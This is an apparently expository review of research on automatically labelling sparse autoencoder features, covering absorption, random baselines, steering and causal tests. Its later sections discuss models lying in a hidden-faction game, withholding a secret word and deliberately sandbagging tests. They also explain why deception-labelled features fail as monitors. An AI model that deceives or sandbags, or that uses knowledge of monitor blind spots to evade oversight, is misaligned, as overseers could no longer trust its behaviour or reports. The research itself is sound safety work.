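Each label on the left could be accurate for its own document. But someone who saw only the label about Greta Van Fleet would expect the feature not to activate on text about casinos or healthcare. The labels on the right avoid that mistake mostly because they are vague.

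This contrast isn't strong evidence that feature 7541 is unusual. Five passages from an article about a band are likely to be about the band whatever feature selected them, and Sun and colleagues accept that labels for any SAE feature may overfit the context. A useful control would be to label random passages from the same documents.

They did run a more demanding test, which steers the model and examines what it writes:

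1. Gemma 2 2B reads at least 400 tokens of web text. The team records the phrases of five or more tokens on which each feature of an opposite pair fires.
2. The model continues the text three times: once normally, and once with its activations pushed towards each of the two features.
3. Gemini judges whether each continuation is more like the phrases for one feature, more like those for the other, or unclear.
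4. The team counts the cases in which steering changed the judgement, and works out how many changed in the intended direction.

For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes were in the intended direction, and for another in layer 12, 76.5% were, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The team considered only pairs with at least 40 changes, and 40 coin tosses would come up at least 75% heads only about once in a thousand tries. Steering with these features therefore seems to move the model towards particular ideas in the document.

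The team then had Gemini compare the continuations with phrases from other documents on which the same features fired. Across the 11 best-performing pairs, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. For features 7541 and 2009, it rose from 4% to 71%.

We would expect this if feature 7541 had no fixed topic and took on a different one in each document. But the feature could have a constant meaning too abstract for Gemini to recognise, and Sun and colleagues can't rule this out. Running the same test on ordinary features would help. If a feature for sport produced far fewer unclear judgements when Gemini used phrases from other documents, the case for context binding would be stronger.

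If the context-binding explanation is right, an accurate label would have to refer to the document, for example "one of the main ideas currently under discussion". An explainer given only isolated excerpts couldn't work out such a label, and a scorer couldn't apply it to a 32-token excerpt.

Gemini could answer "unclear", and did so rarely for phrases from the same document but most of the time for phrases from other documents. This suggests that a language model doesn't always force a pattern onto the evidence if its instructions allow another answer, though explainers have to write a label, which is harder than comparing texts.

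### Accurate labels in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether label scores depend on the model having learned anything. They used the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of them:

- the ordinary trained model
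- a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals in each weight matrix
- a version with random weights except in the embeddings, which turn each token into its first list of numbers, and in the matrix that turns the final list into predictions
- the original model before any training
- a control that has the trained weights but receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time it occurs

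Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then did the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks had noticeably lower scores. Anthropic's researchers had also found a clear difference between trained and randomised networks in 2023, in a one-layer model.

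In the control, words never reach the network, so its features can't respond to them consistently. The explainer still had to label these features, and the themes it invented failed the fuzzing test. The test can therefore detect labels written for noise, at least on average, so the high scores for randomised networks need another explanation.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and randomised networks by measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. They took the examples that activated a feature most strongly and worked out the share p of the total activation that fell on each token. They then calculated the entropy of these shares:

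H = −Σ p log₂ p

If all the activation falls on one token, H is 0 bits. If it is spread evenly over 16 tokens, H is 4 bits.

| Network | Label scores | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | well above chance | rises in later layers |
| Randomised | similar to trained in the largest model | tends to be low, with no such rise |
| Control (noise as input) | near chance | high throughout |

The randomised networks' features mostly fire on one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features in later layers fire on a wider range of tokens and so have higher entropy, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. But high entropy alone isn't evidence of an abstract concept, so entropy is useful only alongside a label score. A feature that fires equally often on 16 synonyms has the same entropy as one that fires equally often on 16 unrelated words, and the control has high entropy because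 its features fire on arbitrary tokens.

The two measures together also make the similar label scores less surprising. A feature that fires on one word is easy to label and easy to test with fuzzing, because the scorer only has to check whether the marked token is that word. Labels for the trained networks' features scored about the same, although those features were probably harder to describe.

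### Why a random network can have meaningful features

The simplest explanation of these results is that the labels for the randomised networks are right. A random network processes a word in much the same way each time it appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a label such as "the word 'bank'" may be accurate.

Heap and colleagues show how this could work with a simplified model. Suppose z is a long list recording which of many properties a token has, most of them absent. The network stores it as a shorter list of numbers, x:

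x = Dz + noise

Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The properties are still there, but the directions that represent them have changed from D to WD. An SAE that could find the properties in x may also be able to find them in Wx. This argument doesn't cover the non-linear steps in a real network, but when the team passed artificial data through small random networks, the outputs were still sparse.

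The random networks made even unstructured noise look sparser, so some of the structure that an SAE finds in a random network may come from the network rather than the text. But such structure probably wouldn't lead to good labels, given the control's results. This evidence is incomplete because the control used trained weights. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

The paper concludes that a high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. It doesn't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models. An earlier version was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which fits the view that the labels are accurate.

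*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a similar point about image networks. Randomising the top layers changes some statistics of the activations only slightly, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same. But the lower layers kept their trained weights, so the argument applies less directly to a fully randomised model.

A randomised network is still a valuable comparison for finding out what training has added. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that kind of error, but it wouldn't change the result for the Pythia models, where labels do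 much better than chance in random networks too.

The paper recommends comparing a finding with several alternatives, such as a network with only one block of layers randomised or one that is partly trained. For example, if a feature's label scores equally well whether or not the later layers are trained, those layers probably didn't create the pattern, though the label could still be accurate.

Results may also differ for other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues mention a study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that rare words already carry meaning in ordinary language, but a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to anything rare in the record of a game.

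### Randomising the SAE instead of the model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model's trained weights and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder determines the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The team compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with three restricted kinds:

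- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the directions stay at their random starting values.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 random features of each SAE using up to 15 of each feature's strongest examples. It then used each label to classify 50 texts that activated the feature and 50 random texts that did not. This test produced the average scores mentioned earlier, about 0.87 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one. In the frozen-encoder SAE, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

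Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

The soft-frozen result is less striking than it first appears. Its encoder is free to learn when each feature should fire, and that is what the label describes. The limit on the decoder is also fairly loose. If r is the random starting direction and t is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, training can move the feature to

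d = 0.8r + 0.6t

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. The activations in this model have 2,304 entries, so two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can therefore be about 30 times as close to a meaningful direction as a random one would be. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of a given true direction, but a feature could be useful without being that close.

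They also tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95. Accuracy at detecting a concept from a single feature fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. This supports their claim that such scores depend little on how far the directions move. But the encoder was still free to learn, and they don't report label scores for the stricter limits.

The frozen encoder is a better test of labels, because what each feature responds to is largely random. Most of its features scored 0.7 or lower, so the label score did reflect the difference. The 30% that scored higher may well have accurate labels, because a random direction in a trained model can pick out similar texts, as it did in BERT, and with 73,728 features the SAE had many chances to include such directions.

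In a separate experiment, the team generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some of which were active much more often than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequently active. If SAEs for language models behave the same way, many of their features could be mixtures of the concepts the model represents. An explainer could still label such a mixture accurately if the texts that activate it have something in common.

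## Accurate-looking labels with hidden exceptions

A label can fit every example people have checked and nearly all new ones, yet fail every time on one common word. A feature labelled "words starting with s" might fire on "sun", "seven" and "Spain" but never on "state". The label describes a real pattern well but misses a consistent exception. Such exceptions arise from the way SAEs divide concepts among their features.

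### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature in a smaller one. For example, separate features for commas, full stops and question marks might replace a single punctuation feature. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and cite a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the larger one's features represent new concepts.

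Feature splitting does not always make labels misleading. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports two features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and one for those that start with a capital "L". The label "starts with L" is too broad for either feature, but adding "lowercase" or "capital" corrects it.

Feature absorption is a less orderly kind of split, in which a general feature stops firing on certain cases that have a more specific feature. Bussmann and colleagues show this in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone who studied the larger SAE might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily"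 as a female name.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with s" as a direction s and the word "state" as a direction t. The two directions are at right angles, and each has length 1. The word "state" starts with s, so the model's activation on it is s + t. On other words that start with s, the activation is just s, leaving aside everything else the model represents about them.

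An SAE with two units, A and B, can reconstruct these activations in two ways:

| | What A adds | What B adds | Active on "state" | Reconstruction of "state" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s | t | A and B | s + t |
| Absorbed | s | s + t | B only | s + t |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but absorption needs one active unit where the separate solution needs two. SAE training penalises active units, so it favours absorption.

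For this to work, A must fire on other words that start with s but not on "state". It can do so by measuring the activation along s − t, which gives (s − t) · s = 1 on "sun" and (s − t) · (s + t) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "state". A still adds exactly "starts with s" to the reconstruction, so the label correctly describes the direction that A represents but not when A fires.

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, including when it is only partial. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, so that A measures s − δt and B adds t + δs. On "state", A fires at 1 − δ and B fires at 1, and the reconstruction is perfect for any δ:

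(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

If p is the share of tokens that are "state" and q the share that are other words starting with s, the average total activation is

p(2 − δ) + q

If the penalty is proportional to activation, it falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at full absorption. The reduction is also proportional to p, so the incentive for absorption is strongest for common words.

The proof allows B's direction to grow longer than 1. Many SAEs fix the length of every direction, so B has to fire at √2 ≈ 1.41 on "state", which still gives a smaller penalty than the 2 from separate units. If the penalty counts active units instead, partial absorption doesn't reduce it, but full absorption still reduces the count by one.

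Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known directions. An SAE with four units recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair and recovered the other two correctly.

The general concept's unit can fire too weakly even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When it did so in 95% of cases, the general unit fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 with both concepts present. In another test, where the general concept varied in strength, its unit fired at only 0.22 with both concepts at full strength, and not at all when the general concept fell to 0.75.

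### The first-letter test

To look for absorption in real models, researchers need a concept for which they know the right answer on every input, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of words. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and recorded the model's activations on that word. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all the numbers in the activation, to predict the new word's first letter. For each letter, they compared the probe with the SAE feature whose direction best matched the probe's. The probe did better than the features of any SAE they tested.

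In one SAE for layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

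The team then set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction before zeroing it. So on this word, the information about the first letter was in a feature that anyone would label "the word 'short'".

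Chanin and colleagues turned this into a procedure for measuring absorption:

1. Find the main feature or features for a letter. Where a letter has split, as "L" did, use all the features that clearly improve the classification.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much the model's answer depends on each active feature.
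4. Count a case of absorption if one feature has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe gets right.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider SAEs, which have more room for features devoted to single words, and in sparser ones. Making an SAE less sparse causes the letter features to miss fewer tokens, but they also fire more often on words that start with other letters.

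Bussmann and colleagues report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a standard design that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. The SAE had 65,536 features, with an average of 40 active on each token. The rate comes from the test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard evaluations for SAEs. That test extends the original measure to include partial absorption and cases where several features share the role, so some of the 0.49 may come from features that fired weakly.

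The rate for first letters probably doesn't apply to concepts in general, because every common word is a possible exception to a letter feature, and a large SAE has features for many of those words. Absorption would have fewer chances to occur with a concept that has fewer common special cases. However, the original measure is conservative, because it counts only cases in which a single feature clearly dominates and the main features don't fire at all.

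### What an exception does to a label

Suppose that 50,000 words in a corpus of a million tokens start with s, and that 500 of them are "state". A feature fires on all 50,000 except those 500. The label "words starting with s" then has a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 1.00, but it is wrong on every occurrence of "state". In a collection of government documents where "state" makes up a fifth of the words starting with s, its precision would be 0.80. (Chanin and colleagues grade the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms: a feature with low recall for "starts with S" gives that label low precision.)

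The usual pipeline is unlikely to reveal the exception, because "state" is never the active token in the examples given to the explainer. If a fuzzing test marks 100 random inactive tokens, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is "state", and even then one wrong answer would barely change the score.

One of Kim and colleagues' experts may have found a real example in Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13143, a "sta" feature, fires on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford" but seemingly not on "state", which activates feature 13256. The labels of both features looked right until the expert compared the two features.

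This looks like absorption, but nobody tested whether feature 13256 also carries the information that "state" starts with "sta". The default cosine similarity cut-off of 0.40 would also make the comparison miss many cases of absorption. Since feature 1085 had a similarity of only 0.12 to the "starts with S" direction, it might never have appeared beside feature 6510.

An absorbed case and an overly broad label both lower precision, but they need different remedies.

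| Feature fires on | Label | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | animals | dogs |
| Tokens starting with lowercase "l" | starts with L | starts with lowercase "l" |
| Tokens starting with "s", apart from "short" and perhaps others | starts with S | no short one |

In the first two rows, the missing cases share something that a better label can mention. In the third, they have nothing in common except that each has its own feature. A label could list them, but someone would have to find them first, and the list might differ for another SAE trained on the same model. The fault is mainly in the feature, and no explainer could fix it with a better phrase.

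For a label like "starts with s", a program can find the exceptions by running every token that starts with s through the model. For female names or days of the week, a researcher could test a list. No such list exists for a label like "deception", where a hidden exception could do the most harm.

### Similar texts that fail to activate a feature

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) presents a test that needs neither a list nor a label. The paper defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to its activating examples, which is roughly the precision a perfect description of those examples would have.

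For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, ten of them from the strongest activations. GPT-4.1-mini read the excerpts and wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because some labels were too general.

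Their main test used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Most features scored well, but of 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82, though not plausibly the 23.

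To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, annotators compared texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. They rated one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated.

This makes poor imitation an unlikely explanation, but the failures could still follow a consistent rule. A feature might fire on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but not on "never stop" because it responds only to contractions, and a person may well see no difference between the three phrases. Absorption is therefore only one possible cause of low sensitivity. The language model and the annotators may instead have both missed a rule like this, in which case a better label would solve the problem.

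High sensitivity doesn't rule out absorption either. In the example with 500 occurrences of "state", a set of ten new texts that each use one random word starting with s would include "state" only about 10% of the time, and the feature would probably still score 0.9 when it did.

Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. In SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of similar texts that failed to activate a feature roughly doubled. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in SAEs with more active features per token. Both trends match those for absorption, and both remained when Tian and colleagues controlled for how often the features fire.

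The averages cover only some of each SAE's features. The team left out features that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules excluded 51% of features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million, so the results provide little evidence about rare features or those that depend on long passages.

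### Nested autoencoders

The best-known attempt to prevent absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. The one that Bussmann and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 features in a fixed order. Training requires the first 2,048 to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, then the first 6,144, and so on through five sizes. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

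Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the five sizes m

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose unit A, for "starts with s", is among the first 2,048 features and unit B, for "state", comes later. On "state", the smallest reconstruction can't use B. If A fires, only t is missing and the squared error is 1. If A doesn't fire, both s and t are missing and the error is 2. Turning A off on "state" therefore increases the error, which an ordinary SAE avoids because B is always available. But if A and B are in the same group, every reconstruction includes both or neither, so nesting doesn't discourage absorption. This may explain some of the absorption that remains.

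Bussmann and colleagues compared this SAE with the BatchTopK SAE of the same size, again with an average of 40 active features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, which seems a modest price for a tenfold reduction in absorption.

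Label scores barely reflected the improvement. GPT-4o-mini labelled 1,000 features from each SAE and used the labels to predict when each feature would fire, and the two designs got similar scores. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found an even clearer mismatch when they increased the size of SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Label scores generally rose for every design, but absorption also got worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. Someone who chose an SAE by its label scores would therefore tend to choose one with more hidden exceptions.

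Tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, show a similar trade-off between features and reconstruction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that Matryoshka SAEs had the best features of the five designs tested but reconstructed the data poorly. They also did worse when few features could be active at once, apparently because many features never fired. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data best but had poor features.

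Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a labeled feature may have no counterpart in the next SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that earlier hierarchical SAEs don't record which specific features belong to which general one. If they did, the label for "starts with s" could refer readers to the feature for "state".

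But an explicit hierarchy is useful only if it makes sense. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six SAE designs on image models, including one with a built-in fixed tree. In that design, specific features reliably fired together with their general ones, but many were more abstract than the features above them or had no clear meaning.

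Grandien and colleagues also found a subtler form of absorption that nesting doesn't remove. The general feature stays active, but it tends to weaken as the specific one gets stronger. This soft absorption matters to anyone who ignores weak activations as noise. Suppose "starts with s" fires on "state" at a tenth of its normal strength. The label is correct if any activation above zero counts, which is the usual standard, but with a cut-off at half the normal strength, "state" becomes an exception again. They studied only images, so we don't yet know how common this is in language models.

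Matryoshka SAEs lost sensitivity as they grew, like the other designs Tian and colleagues tested. Since their nesting greatly reduces absorption, this suggests many of the failures have another cause.

### Features that vanish when a noun gains an adjective

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether the SAE features that fire on a noun keep firing when adjectives come before it, as one might expect since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. They took 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives to each, and recorded which features were active on the noun itself before and after each addition.

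Typically, 20% to 60% of the original features were no longer active. The share rose with the number of adjectives and was often higher in deeper layers. The pattern was broadly similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some loss is unavoidable in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active, because any new feature has to replace an old one. But the losses also occurred in SAEs without that limit.

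Absorption could explain some of these losses if, for example, a feature for yellow objects fired in place of a more general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same trend. Their evidence suggests that many features dropped below their firing threshold. In the smallest model, among lost features that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% were close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In the middle layers, about 60% of all lost features had been active earlier, usually on the noun itself. So the model may have represented the concept a few layers before the SAE stopped detecting it.

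These percentages don't measure how often labels are wrong. A feature that fires on a noun directly after "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them, and a good label would predict that. The features that stopped firing also had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed active, so some may never have had a reliable label. A more direct test would count only features whose labels name the object, such as "shovels" or "garden tools", and check how many still fire on "yellow shovel".

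## Labels read as statements of what a feature does

A label written from activating texts describes when a feature fires. People who search labels often want to know something else, such as whether a model is lying. For a feature labelled "deception", the reasoning that connects the two goes roughly like this:

1. The feature fires on texts about deception.
2. So it represents deception.
3. So the model uses it when it deceives someone.
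4. So if the feature fires on a new input, the model is deceiving someone, and if it stays silent, the model is not.

A label can accurately describe the texts a feature fires on and still mislead about what the feature represents or does. A feature that fires on texts about deception may represent something else those texts share, just as a supposed reasoning feature may only detect the word "wait". Even a feature that does represent deception may help the model follow the plot of a spy novel and play no part when the model itself lies.

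Even a feature that the model uses when it lies can be a poor lie detector. Suppose it fires on 90% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 replies, it fires on 90 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the replies it fires on are deceptive.

### Swapping a neuron's value between prompts

In the second half of their 2023 study, Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons in the way their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", the test works like this:

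1. The model reads "The year after 2000 is", and the researchers record the neuron's activation.
2. The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that affects this task.

The team chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of the labels (27%): numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plurals. They wrote two tasks for each, such as converting miles to kilometres, naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense, and checked that GPT-2 XL could do them. For each task they made 256 random pairs of prompts and counted how often the swap produced the expected answer.

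They swapped single neurons and groups ranging from 1% of the neurons under test to all of them. They chose the groups at random, by how confidently GPT-4's labels named the concept, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept's words in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as the random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than random neurons but far less than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept (about 1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the effect. The team found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

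Swapping neurons one at a time may explain part of the labels' poor results. If an answer depends on a thousand neurons, swapping one will barely affect it, and this test counts only a complete change of answer. Huang and colleagues also doubt that individual neurons are the right level of analysis. But this can't explain all of the poor results, because whole groups of neurons with labels about the same concept also did no better than random groups.

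Neurons that did track the concept's words had strong effects as a group, so the labels probably picked out the wrong neurons. Huang and colleagues say the result is unsurprising given the labels' low precision and recall. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using those labels to decide which neurons to edit, but much weaker evidence about whether an accurate label would reveal a neuron's role.

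### Features that detect without controlling

More recent work has found features that detect something well but don't seem to control the related behaviour. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports an SAE feature that distinguishes things a model knows about from things it doesn't, with an AUC of 0.814, but steering with single features did not change how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge.

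Removing 200 features at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, although the paper's title describes the result as inducing hallucinations. If removing one feature has no effect, that may therefore mean only that the model spreads the job over many features.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) finds a similar gap between detecting deception and controlling it. Its classifiers were trained directly on a model's activations, so the gap also occurs without SAEs or automatically generated labels.

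### Features described by the tokens they promote

For some features, the effect on the output is easier to describe than the input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, although the texts that trigger it have no simple pattern. An explainer given those texts will probably write a vague or wrong label, whereas one given a list of the words the feature promotes only has to identify what they have in common. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argues that a full description needs to cover both the input and the output.

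Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to work out which tokens a feature promotes, without needing texts that activate it. They then tested features with a coherent set of promoted tokens by setting each one to zero on the text where it fires most strongly. The model's score for the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparison features of similar size that fired at the same position but had no coherent set of promoted tokens, the median was 0.02 to 0.13. This test confirms that the features affect the next word, but claiming a role such as "used in lying" would need more evidence.

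### The "gender bias awareness" feature

There are few clear cases of a later check changing a published conclusion that was based on labels. In the best documented one, a developer tested its own claims. Earlier in 2024, Anthropic had reported that amplifying a feature related to scam emails made its model Claude write one, which it would normally refuse to do. From experiments like this, the company concluded that features shape the model's behaviour as well as correlate with concepts in the input, and that they are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world.

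Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested this more systematically. The researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, turned each one up and down, and measured the effect with standard sets of multiple-choice questions.

Many features did what their labels suggest. Turning up "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" reduced overall social bias by about 3%.

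Raising the "Gender bias awareness" feature from the lowest to the highest setting in the usable range increased the model's gender bias score by 10%, contrary to what the label suggests. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age bias. The anti-abortion feature moved answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration moved them by only 3.9%.

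Anthropic cautions that its automated labels capture the topic of the texts on which a feature fires, but not necessarily the direction of its effect. A feature could fire both on "women are bad at maths" and on an article objecting to that claim. "Gender bias" would be a fair label, but the word "awareness" adds an attitude that the activating texts may not support. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the steered model overemphasised gender in its answers and the test counted this as bias.

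The post qualifies the earlier conclusion without overturning it. Features do influence behaviour, but the texts that activate them don't reliably predict how. The evidence is limited because the team tested 29 features out of millions, sampled only ten answers per question, and applied the steering to the user's question as well as to the reply.

### Labels about deception

DeLeeuw and colleagues had models play a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players ask which side it is on. Features with deception labels stayed mostly inactive while the models lied. In Gemma 2, only one of the features the researchers expected to activate did so reliably, and its label was about secrecy in interactions. Even if the other labels are accurate, an inactive feature doesn't prove that the model is being honest.

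They also steered over 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B by hand, using an SAE from the company Goodfire. Turning features with deception-related labels all the way down didn't stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. This is less surprising if the deception features were already inactive, as most were in Gemma, because turning off an inactive feature changes nothing.

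There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented lying but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up the feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions, an effect that would be hard to predict from the label. The prompt also told the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so the model may have treated its lies as moves in a game.

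In a separate test on insider trading in the same paper, the features that best separated compliant from non-compliant cases had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues themselves take these labels as a sign that the SAE captures ethical decision-making. But the four labels they list concern trading, market regulation and structured data, and none mentions ethics. The two groups of cases may just have differed in how much they dealt with placing a trade.

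*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports a more positive result for labels. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce what a block of neurons computes rather than to reconstruct the model's activations. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. Steering down the ten most common "deception features" made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Steering down only the two labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information" had the same effect, while other pairs from the ten made the model reveal the word 45.8% of the time on average.

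These two labels do seem informative about the features' role. But keeping a secret on instruction is closer to confidentiality than to lying, so the result supports "secrets/confidentiality" better than "deception feature". The steering was also extreme. Steering down subtracted five times a feature's activation, which left it at minus four times its original value rather than zero, a state that never occurs naturally. Steering up made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had been withholding it, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels.

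*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging*, a forum post, tested whether steering features related to deception or to awareness of being tested could undo sandbagging, which means doing badly on a test on purpose. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities by adding noise to a model's weights or activations. While looking through the labels in Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers were surprised to find one that sounded like sandbagging: "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage". They used a system prompt to make the model sandbag on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered 15 features and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

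recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

Some features with relevant labels did better than unrelated ones, but a feature for Japanese emoticons also worked, and the researchers call the results ambiguous. Part of the recovery could come from disruption alone. The questions have four options, so a model that steering had reduced to guessing would get 25% right, which counts as a recovery of about 22%. A reader of the post asked what steering in a random direction would do, and that comparison is needed to tell how much of the recovery comes from disruption.

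An argument about machine consciousness also relies heavily on deception labels. In *LLMs Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered features related to deception and roleplay in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and asked it whether it was conscious. According to a summary by the company AE Studio, the model answered yes 96% of the time when they suppressed these features and 16% of the time when they amplified them. AE Studio argues that if claims of consciousness were only roleplay, amplifying the features should have made them more common.

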